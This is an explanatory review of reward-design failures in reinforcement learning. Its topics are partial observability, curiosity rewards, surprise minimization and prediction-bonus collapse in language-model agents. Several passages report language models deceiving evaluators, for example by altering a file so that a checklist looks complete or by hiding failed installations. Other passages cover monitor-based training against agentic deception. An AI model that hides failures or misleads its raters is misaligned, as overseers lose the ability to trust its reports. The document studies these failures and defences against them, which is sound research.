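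This separates what the evaluator wants, which only she knows, from what happened, which somebody else may know better. But it requires the designers to know what she overlooks. Lang and Forré relax this requirement a little. A substitute for the true model of the evaluator will do if it can represent every return and every set of ratings that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from large pretrained models, whose internal representations may translate linearly into human concepts. They haven't tested this, and the pretrained model would have to predict both the facts and people's mistakes about them.

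### From toy terminals to language models

Lang and Forré cite experiments from 2024 that fit the theory. In one, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. In another, models misled people who had too little time or skill to check answers and programs.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares language models before and after RLHF on measures including "belief misalignment", and uses further reinforcement learning to reduce deception. Its starting expectation is that RLHF should generally reduce deception. That is consistent with the terminal examples, because people can penalize the falsehoods they notice and still reward the ones they miss.

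A more direct application comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They start from the gap between J_obs and J but argue that explicit belief models don't transfer to open-ended tasks, because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand. They add a second language model, the monitor, which reads the agent's full record and reports any deception. A fixed verifier checks each report and gives it a score V. The monitor tries to maximize V, and the agent tries to maximize

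R_obs − λV

where R_obs is the reward for what the evaluator sees and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the CUDA example, hiding errors scores 4.5, open installation scores 3.5, and half of the installations fail. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 points for each makes hiding the worse plan. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium of their game is free of deception. An imperfect verifier also works if its errors are too small to change which reports score best and the remaining penalty is large enough.

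They trained Gemma and Qwen models with four to eight billion parameters on role-playing, question answering with search, and online shopping. Compared with the strongest rival methods, their method reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% and raised success without deception by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when a noticeably weaker model monitored the agent.

These results support the view that deception earns reward because evaluators see only part of the record, since showing them the rest makes deception less common. The results don't test whether people's beliefs follow the model of Lang and colleagues, and they don't help when the full record is unavailable. Even a full record might not be enough if the consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which people mispredict how an interaction will affect them afterwards. For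 example, an evaluator could read the full log of a successful installation and not foresee that the installation will break another program next week.

### When a helpful assistant hides something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant should sometimes reduce what people can see. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Each may also see things that the other doesn't.

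An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. For example, a complete list is more informative than a shortened version, because anyone can shorten the list but restoring the missing entries requires further information.

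An assistant that shares the human's goal may have no reason to hide errors. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging disabled, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she doesn't run it, because she would lose 0.5 points on average. If the assistant turns logging back on, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 points on average, so the best assistant reveals its failures.

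But Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why even an assistant with the right goal might interfere.

**The assistant knows something the user doesn't.** A user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it does best to interfere with what she sees by removing the incompatible versions from the list. It has no need to interfere if it has no private information or can communicate freely with her. Whether the removal counts as interference also depends on the definition. If the user knows the assistant's policy, she can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, so the policy as a whole gives her useful information. If interference is judged by the whole policy, there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the user and one for the assistant, that avoids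 it.

An assistant may distort what a user sees in order to learn what she prefers. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers on a cluster, and she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand. Both are built for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals the more important preference, which helps it schedule later jobs. The assistant no longer has this reason if the two can communicate in both directions, or if she plays optimally, for instance by using her choice of brand as a code for the other preference, though people are unlikely to do that.

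**The human makes mistakes.** A user must choose between two flags for a command. The wrong flag is worth 0 points, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better flag. Suppose she chooses the better flag with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in value she expects between the flags and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, she earns an average of 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that only 1 point is at stake.

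This reason applies even when neither side has private information, so better communication doesn't remove it. It disappears if she always chooses optimally, and it also depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. At β = 0.1, when her choices are much closer to random, the manual is better, scoring 2.60 points versus 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β, there is some game in which the best assistant interferes, but this doesn't mean that less careful people generally need less information.

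Another simulation involved a human choosing among five products. She saw one attribute of each product, while the assistant saw another attribute of some of them and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, it helped to hide four of the five, which made the choice for her, but when she chose more carefully, hiding too many wasted what she knew. If the assistant had no private information, hiding products only made the outcome worse.

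### Is all interference gaming?

An assistant that removes incompatible versions from a list interferes with observations, but it isn't gaming the reward function, because the removal raises the intended reward. A rule against all interference would also forbid the short summary of the manual.

Whether interfering with an observation counts as gaming depends on what the person does with it. In the terminal examples, the evaluator just rates the log, so hiding a failure improves only the rating and is rightly treated as gaming. In the assistance games, the person acts on what she sees, and withholding part of it can lead her to a better decision.

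This distinction is less useful for checking a real assistant, because people can use the same log both for ratings and for decisions. The proofs also assume that the assistant already has the right goal, which nobody can tell from a shortened log. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. An assistant that can send messages could often state its reason for hiding a version, or ask which kind of computer the user prefers. If it hides things without saying so, it is reasonable to suspect gaming until someone has checked the full log.

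## The noisy television: rewarding prediction error

A *curiosity reward* needs no evaluator to read logs or watch videos. The agent trains a forward model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The reward is the size of the model's mistake:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

Designers add such a reward when the task's own reward comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a 3D maze of nine rooms in which an agent received 1 point only for reaching a goal far from its start. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

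The forward model learns from what the agent observes, so its prediction errors are usually small in familiar places and large in new ones. The agent therefore earns less and less reward for seeing the same image, and does better by moving on.

Rewarding prediction error can work even without a task reward. In the same study, curious agents that never received the game score collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 70% to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the model represented the images. In Breakout, an agent gets more reward for hitting bricks, which creates unfamiliar patterns, than for losing, which brings back a starting screen that the model already predicts well. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke.

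### Why static keeps paying

Suppose a camera returns images of 200 pixels, each either 0 or 1. A television shows static, with every pixel an independent coin flip at every step. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so even a perfect model has an error of √(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07. A corridor always shows the same image. An untrained model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel also starts with an error of 7.07 there, but assume each step in the corridor reduces that error by 10%.

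| Place | Reward at step 1 | Step 11 | Step 51 | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7.07 | 2.47 | 0.04 | 71 |
| Television | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7,071 |

The television gives the agent as much reward in ten steps as the corridor ever will. Adding corridors only delays the point at which the television gives more. A maze with 100 different corridors would give about 7,071 in total, which the television matches in 1,000 steps and then exceeds.

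The camera works properly throughout, so this isn't input tampering. The designers wanted the agent to learn, but they rewarded it for prediction errors, which matches their goal only where the model can correct those errors. Reversing the sign of the reward creates the opposite problem, because an agent rewarded for accurate prediction does best where nothing happens.

### The maze with a television

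Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their games, so they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran for long enough. These agents also received a point for reaching the goal, which may have helped them once they had found it by chance. The experiment is good evidence that a television can delay learning for a long time, but it doesn't show that every curious agent gets stuck permanently.

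The television agents didn't predict raw pixels. The study had compared four ways of representing an image:

- **Pixels** keep all the information, but the model has to predict every irrelevant detail. This worked badly in every environment.
- **Random features** come from a network with fixed, random weights. They are stable but may lose something important.
- **Autoencoder features** come from a network trained to compress images. They keep most of the information, possibly including noise.
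- **Inverse-dynamics features** come from a network trained to work out which action the agent took between two images. They should leave out things the agent can't affect.

The experimenters tested the random and the inverse-dynamics features with the television. Inverse-dynamics features should ignore a screen that flickers on its own, because the flicker contains no information about the agent's action. This reasoning doesn't apply to a television with a remote control, because a new picture shows that the agent has pressed the button.

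Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found the same trap in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent kept going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the doorway it was impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent across. This agent averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

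### What the repairs change

A prediction can be wrong because the model has seen few similar cases, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks information or capacity, or because its training has failed to find a good solution. Curiosity rewards rely on the lack of similar cases. The repairs try to pay for that and leave out the rest, especially the randomness. In this table, o′ is the next observation, and a hat marks a prediction:

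| Repair | Reward | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | ‖φ(o′) − φ̂(o′)‖² | predicts features φ in place of pixels |
| Random network distillation | ‖f(o′) − f̂(o′)‖² | predicts a fixed function f of the image itself |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of several models' predictions | replaces error with disagreement |
| Estimated noise | ‖o′ − ô′‖² − ησ̂² | subtracts the predicted variance, weighted by η |
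| Learning progress | earlier error − current error | pays for improvement |

*Random network distillation* uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. The predictor learns to produce the same numbers from the same image. The target's output for a given image never changes, so the prediction error has no random component and mostly measures how unfamiliar the image is. With this error added to the game score as a reward, agents averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human.

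But a television can keep showing unfamiliar images. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that worked like a television, replacing the game image with pictures from a large collection. It trapped both the agents that used random network distillation and those that used inverse-dynamics features.

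An ensemble avoids this by training several forward models on the same experience and rewarding the agent when their predictions differ. In a new corridor, they do. On static, the models should all end up predicting 0.5 for each pixel, so they agree and the reward disappears, even though every prediction is wrong. The drawback is having to train and run several models.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own repair needs only one network, which predicts both the next image and the variance σ̂² of each pixel. In its simplest form, training minimizes

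½ · [(o′ − ô′)²/σ̂² + log σ̂²]

for every pixel. A higher predicted variance makes mistakes cheaper but increases the second term, so the best σ̂² equals the average squared error. For a pixel of static, both are 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward averages zero. In small grid mazes, a television hardly affected agents with this reward, but it greatly reduced the number of states that agents rewarded for plain error visited.

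The network can also wrongly treat something it hasn't learned yet as noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation between the two, and that the estimates may become less reliable in unfamiliar territory. This is a weakness in a reward for exploring, which is meant to lead the agent into unfamiliar territory.

### Error minus the error that cannot be reduced

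Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a more ambitious goal, which is to reward improvement on everything the agent has visited so far. Checking the model against its whole history at every step would be far too slow, but most of the sum cancels. Suppose the error on one observation is 7 when the agent makes it, and later training brings this down to 5 and then 4. The improvements are 2 and 1, and their total is simply 7 − 4. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the agent can therefore receive the whole amount at once:

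r = e(θ_t) − E[e(θ_∞)]

Here e(θ_t) is the current model's error and E[e(θ_∞)] is the average error a fully trained model would still make. For static, that average is 7.07.

Nobody knows this remaining error in advance. Two curiosity rewards that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 amount to different guesses:

| Reward | What it subtracts from the current error |
|---|---|
| Raw error (Schmidhuber, 1991) | zero |
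| One-step progress (Schmidhuber, 1991) | the error on the same observation after one training update |
| Curiosity-Critic | a second network's estimate of the remaining error |

Zero is the right guess in a world without randomness. One-step progress should do better on static, but it has a less obvious flaw. Suppose each update moves every prediction 1% closer to the image just seen. The error on that image then falls by about 0.07, which is rewarded as progress even though the model is no better at predicting the next burst of static. In a half-learned corridor with an error of 3, the reward would be only 0.03. Real networks don't update this evenly, so the flaw may be less severe in practice.

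The second network, called the critic, learns from the same after-update errors. If its output matched their average exactly, the average reward would be the same as with one-step progress. The critic's advantage presumably comes from averaging out random variation over many visits and from applying what it learns in one place to similar ones.

### The half-noisy grid

Bhaskara and Wang tested these rewards on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always shows the same 200-pixel image, and neighbouring cells show shifted versions of each other's images. In the right half, every visit produces a new image with pixels set by coin flips, which gives the noise floor of 7.07 calculated above. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time. The forward model must predict a cell's image from its row and column.

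After 35,000 steps, the experimenters measured the model's average error on the predictable half. These are averages over five runs:

| Reward | Final error, predictable half | Share of late steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on images | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
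| Random network distillation on positions | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for raw error learned nothing useful about the predictable half. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would have worked slightly better. Random network distillation failed when its input was the image, because each burst of static was new. It did fairly well when its input was the agent's position.

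One-step progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement works unusually well here because the grid has no obstacles and the predictable half begins next to the start. Random movement would do much worse in a maze.

The results for visit counts are harder to explain. This reward shrinks the more often the agent has been to a cell. Bhaskara and Wang say it makes agents waste time on noise, but late in training these agents spent more of their time in the predictable half than random agents did, and their model was still far worse. Spending time in the predictable half is evidently not enough, and perhaps it matters which cells the agent visits there and when.

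A small grid is good for isolating the effect of the reward. All the agents had the same kind of forward model and the same rule for choosing moves, and the experimenters knew exactly which errors were reducible. The experiment shows convincingly that rewarding raw prediction error can ruin learning and that a learned noise estimate can prevent this.

This experiment can't show how hard noise is to estimate in other environments. The critic receives the row and column as separate inputs, so it only has to learn that half the columns are noisy. It came within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 steps. A robot's camera doesn't label noisy regions like this, and one image can contain static, a moving cat and an unfamiliar door. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on video games or simulated robots.

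### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, did test a learning-progress reward on camera images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the forward model at intervals and compares it with its previous version:

r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, ô′)

MSE is the current model's mean squared error on the new image, and g is a second network that estimates the logarithm of the error the model's previous version would have made. The current model hasn't trained on the new image yet, so it can't have lowered its error by memorizing a burst of static. If its squared error on a corridor falls from 0.25 to 0.20 between versions, the reward is log(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.22. For static, the error stays at 0.25 and the reward is zero.

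Hou and colleagues also relate the reward to information gain, which is how much new data changes the model's beliefs. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent pursues something close to this. Under Hou and colleagues' assumptions, including noise that follows a fixed bell curve, the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call this relationship monotone, but a lower bound alone doesn't guarantee that more information always brings more reward.

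In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible positions, the agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most positions when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random picture (1,340). Without noise, a rival method did slightly better.

A second test used MountainCar, a simple driving problem, with and without an action that replaced the observation with noise. Hou and colleagues measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered:

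| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

So protection against noise can somewhat reduce exploration when there is no noise. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 percentage points. The inverse-dynamics agent's drop from 90.9% to 12.8% is much clearer.

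### Does better exploration serve the task?

A repaired curiosity reward can help with a task that has its own reward. Suppose an agent receives the task reward plus 0.01 times the curiosity reward, reaching the goal gives 1 point once, and the discount factor is 0.99. If static gives a curiosity reward of 7.07 per step, watching it forever is worth 0.01 × 7.07/(1 − 0.99) = 7.07 points, so the agent should ignore the goal. If a repair reduces the reward for static to zero, the goal is worth more than the static. The rest of the curiosity reward also fades as the model learns the maze, leaving the task reward to guide the agent.

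The repaired reward still contains no information about what the designers want. A cleaning robot with only this reward would vacuum until it could predict what vacuuming does, and then have no reason to continue, however dirty the floor was.

In the game Bank Heist, removing the trap lowered the score. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze. A curious agent with inverse-dynamics features drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new locations. Banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, so the agent scored highly. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted the estimated noise, the agent explored more of the maze and earned fewer points.

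This difference is often hard to see in games, because designers tend to put rewards where a player finds something new. Burda and colleagues suggest this is why curiosity did so well on Atari. They also found games, such as Ice Hockey, in which a curious agent scored worse than a random one.

Adding the game score to the reward doesn't fully solve the problem either. Once agents trained with random network distillation had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began repeating dangerous moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suspect these situations stayed interesting because they are hard to reach and so remained rare in the agents' experience.

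The same agents seldom finished the first level, which has six doors and four keys that each work only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys and leave easier doors closed, even though opening them earns points immediately. The curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agents found this strategy only rarely and by accident.

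## The dark room: rewarding accurate prediction

Reversing the sign of a curiosity reward gives an agent more reward the more closely its observations match its expectations. This agent avoids the noisy television, but it may also avoid everything else. Neuroscientists and philosophers know this problem from a theory about brains.

Predictive processing is the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms also act to keep their surprise low over the long run. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability of o under the organism's model. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 100% has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6.

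By this standard, a dark, silent room looks ideal because nothing in it changes. Yet people and animals don't spend their lives in dark rooms. A book review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must serve some purpose besides reducing surprise.

### Prior beliefs that act like a reward

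Friston and colleagues reply that surprise always depends on a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an organism's states, H[S], from their long-term surprise under a particular model m, H[S|m]. The model contains prior beliefs acquired through natural selection or experience, and a dark room can violate them.

Suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and a daylight scene 50%. Every moment in the dark has a surprise of 4.6, compared with 0.7 in daylight. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might well expect to be in a dark room. If the bat's model gives darkness a probability of 90%, the surprise of being in the dark is 0.1.

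This works only if the belief stays fixed however often observations contradict it, which makes it look more like a preference than a belief. If the person's model learned from the room, the probability of darkness would rise towards 1 and the surprise would disappear.

One can object that the prior beliefs are then doing the work of a reward. Take any reward R(o) on observations, and define a model by

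p(o | m) = exp R(o) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp R(o) over all observations. Then log p(o | m) = R(o) − log Z. Since log Z is a constant, an agent that minimizes surprise under this model over a fixed number of steps behaves exactly like one that maximizes R(o). An animal that "expects" to be well watered goes looking for water, just as an animal rewarded for drinking does.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls these beliefs "prior preferences" and says they keep people out of dark rooms. In its account, agents also value gaining information, so the theory is more than a reward under another name. But anyone who builds a machine this way has to choose its preferences, which are about observations. A cleaning robot that expects clean-looking images could get them by vacuuming or by covering its lens with a photograph of a clean room.

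### An agent that learns what to expect

Designers can also leave the preferences out and let the agent learn what is familiar. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did this with "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". During each episode, a program fits a probability model p_θ to the states the agent has visited so far. The reward for the next state is

r(s) = log p_θ(s)

The program then updates the model to include that state. The agent also receives the model's parameters as input, because its actions affect what will be familiar later.

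Suppose a particular cell of a Tetris board has been empty 95% of the time. Finding it empty again gives a reward of log 0.95 ≈ −0.05, and finding it filled gives log 0.05 ≈ −3.0. A pile that stayed the same would eventually become familiar, but new blocks keep changing it. The agent can keep the board looking familiar by clearing rows, which is also how to play Tetris well.

After training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not die, although it never received the game's reward. Agents in the shooting game Doom learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty instead built ever more varied piles in Tetris and jumped off the cliff.

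Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that new situations arise even if the agent does nothing purposeful. They checked this by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, the surprise-minimizing agent's entropy was 11.9 below that of a randomly acting agent, while a novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise-minimizing agent's entropy was 2.9 below the random agent's, and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 above it. Random play in Berzerk already stays within a narrow range of states, leaving little disorder for an agent to remove. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

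Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same kind of reward to agents in two small worlds. In a map full of randomly moving butterflies, the agent learned to catch them, since a caught butterfly no longer changes the picture. In a maze where nothing moved, the agent stood still.

An agent that sees only part of its world can also lower its surprise by avoiding the unpredictable parts, without making its surroundings any more orderly. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) put surprise-minimizing agents in a set of rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights. The agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall, which had no effect on the lights.

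Berseth and colleagues also showed how a prior can replace a reward. Before a game of Tetris, they filled the model's memory with pictures of a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard. The agent then arranged its blocks to resemble the pictures. This is a convenient way to specify a task, but the designers still set the goal through their choice of pictures.

### Agents that use both signs

Fickinger and colleagues combined the two rewards in one agent. Two policies, Control and Explore, take turns controlling its body. Control's reward is log p_θ(o), which is higher for familiar observations. Explore receives the negative of Control's total reward, so it learns to leave the body where Control will have difficulty making observations predictable. In the rooms with flashing lights, Control first learned to go to a dark room. Explore then learned to go back to the lights, and in response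 Control learned to lock the door.

This agent visited every room over the course of training. Fickinger and colleagues also prove that the method gets within T steps of every state if the agent can always reach some dark room in exactly T steps and no two states can produce the same observation. The second condition rules out the blue-painted lens, which makes many different rooms look identical.

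Hugessen and colleagues instead let a program choose the sign before each episode. It measures the entropy H of the states the agent visited and compares it with the entropy of a random agent:

f = |H − H_random| / H_random

The program comes to favour whichever sign gives the larger f, on the theory that an agent shows control by making its world either much more or much less orderly than chance would. In the maze, the program chose novelty and the agent found the goal. On a large butterfly map, it chose familiarity and the agent caught more than half of the butterflies. But on a small map, avoiding butterflies changed the entropy about as much as catching them, and the agent ended up avoiding them. Since f contains no information about the task, an agent that controls entropy may succeed or fail at it.

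### A prediction bonus for language models

Agents can also earn a bonus for accurate prediction on top of a task reward. Wang (2026) tested this on language-model agents in a July preprint, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The main environment was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text. An agent gets 10 points if it completes the task within 50 steps and nothing otherwise, so an agent early in training rarely receives any reward.

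At every step, the model also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what the environment actually returned and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in this score since the previous step:

r = λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), with λ = 0.1

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the bonus totals λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which can't exceed 0.1, compared with a task reward of 10. The theorem behind potential-based shaping, a standard way to add rewards without changing which policy is best, doesn't apply to this bonus despite the resemblance. The theorem requires a score that is independent of the policy, and Φ depends on the model's own predictions.

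In a run with a four-billion-parameter model, task success rose to 34.4% by step 25 of training, then fell and was zero from step 85 on, while prediction accuracy approached 100%. A smaller model had collapsed by step 30 and a larger one by step 65.

Wang replayed a collapsed model with 1.7 billion parameters for 12 episodes. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and repeated its previous action in 93% of steps. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model. A designer who looked only at prediction score and action validity would have preferred the collapsed model, even though it completed no tasks.

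### How GRPO compares attempts

The reason lies in how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. These attempts form a group. If attempt i has the return R_i, its advantage is

Â_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where R̄ is the group's average return, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the text that the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the update.

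Because attempts are compared with each other, the designers don't need to train a second network to estimate how well the agent should have done. Dividing by σ puts all groups on the same scale, so the model can learn as much from a group with small differences in return as from one with large differences. If every attempt fails and there is no bonus, all the returns are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

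The bonus changes this. Let s_i be the total change in prediction score during attempt i. When every attempt fails, the return is R_i = λs_i, the average is λs̄, and the standard deviation is λσ_s. So

Â_i = λ(s_i − s̄) / (λσ_s + ε) ≈ (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

The coefficient λ cancels out. Making the bonus ten times smaller also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so dividing by it undoes the change. This holds as long as λσ_s is much larger than ε, which was one millionth in these experiments.

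Here is an invented group of four attempts. In the last column, attempt D completes the task and receives 10 points.

| Attempt | Change in prediction score | Advantage, all fail, λ = 0.1 | Advantage, all fail, λ = 0.01 | All fail, λ = 0.1, no division by σ | Advantage if D succeeds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.03 | −0.496 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.01 | −0.500 |
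| C | 0.4 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.01 | −0.504 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −0.03 | 1.500 |

If D succeeds, the prediction scores hardly matter, and training strengthens what the model did in D. If all four fail, training strengthens what the model did in A almost as much as it would a success, because A's predictions improved most. Without the division, the update from four failures would be about forty times smaller.

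In Wang's actual runs, unlike in this example, the program that computed the advantages treated every step as a separate sample, so it pooled up to 200 rewards from the four attempts. With four values, an advantage can't exceed 1.5, but with 200 it can reach about 14, and Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. Pooling steps also explains why the limit of 0.1 on the episode's total gives no protection. The program divides the changes from step to step by their standard deviation, and those changes can keep going up and down even if they add up to almost nothing.

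This pressure reinforces itself. The model moves towards situations it can predict, so it completes fewer tasks, and more groups consist entirely of failures, until every group does. By then the predictions are always right, so Φ stops changing and the bonus is zero at every step. Ring and Orseau's imagined prediction-seeking agent would keep collecting full reward, but this model gets none, so it has no incentive to leave this state.

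### Eleven collapses and some that didn't happen

The preprint lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. Wang published coded versions of many predictions before the runs ended, so readers can check that nobody changed them afterwards. Some were wrong. For example, Wang had expected the largest model to collapse last.

Eleven runs kept the prediction bonus and the usual division by σ throughout and used no countermeasure. All eleven collapsed, with final success rates of at most 2.6%. Seven used the four-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld: two with different random seeds, two with smaller coefficients, two with larger group sizes and one with a variant of GRPO. Another run used the smaller model, and one used the larger model. The last two were in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The count excludes runs in a synthetic environment where the agents rarely succeeded even without the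 bonus.

These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, averaged over the last six checks during training:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 49.5% |
| Prediction bonus, λ = 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Prediction bonus, λ = 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction bonus, λ = 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Prediction bonus, no division by σ | 51.6% |
| No bonus, no division by σ | 52.6% |
| Prediction bonus, groups that fail entirely left out | 39.6% |
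| Prediction bonus, withdrawn early in training | 40.1% |
| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% |

The coefficient λ made no difference, as the formula predicts. The largest advantages were about 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3 for the highest, middle and lowest values of λ. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but success was then about the same with and without the bonus.

The sweep is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because the agents also lost 0.1 points for every invalid action, and this penalty was pooled with the other rewards. If 17.3% of actions are invalid, as for the healthy small model, the penalty alone has a standard deviation of about 0.038. At λ = 0.01, the bonus can't have a standard deviation above 0.01, so λ shouldn't cancel until the model learns to make far fewer invalid actions. Wang acknowledges that the sweep can't separate the effects of the penalty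 and the bonus, and did not record how much each contributed. The baseline runs, which used ordinary GRPO with the same penalty but no bonus, are better evidence because they never collapsed.

The division is not the only cause of the collapse. A random bonus did a lot of damage, but the agent never got stuck at zero, presumably because no behaviour could raise a random score. The model could raise its prediction score by staying where it was. Even a score the model can control doesn't always cause a collapse, since a bonus that counted only improvements in accuracy left success at 28.1%, well below normal but not at zero.

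Nothing Wang tried restored a model once it had collapsed. Switching off the division 70 steps after success first reached zero had no effect over the next 50 steps.

Training with the same bonus didn't collapse under other algorithms, including PPO, which uses a second network to estimate how good a situation is, and RLOO, which compares attempts within a group but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. It did collapse under a GRPO variant that grouped the steps differently but kept the division.

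### Training on predictions without rewarding them

Wang added an auxiliary loss that trained the model to reproduce the correct text word by word, rather than rewarding it for predicting that text correctly. The model succeeded more often, and the obvious explanation is that it had learned how its environment works.

To test this, Wang replaced the correct text with placebos. One used correct descriptions assigned to the wrong steps. Another filled the usual format with random words that had nothing to do with the environment, and a third dropped the format as well. Here are the success rates of the four-billion-parameter model in 140 games after training:

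| Text the model learned to reproduce | Seed 0 | Seed 42 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| Correct description | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| Descriptions from the wrong steps | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Random words in the usual format | 87.1% | not tested in these games |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | not run |

Random words worked at least about as well as the true text. Extra training passes without either kind of text gave 48.6%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Wang concludes that the extra update itself helps by regularizing the model, and suggests that other researchers may have credited world modelling with gains that came from this regularization.

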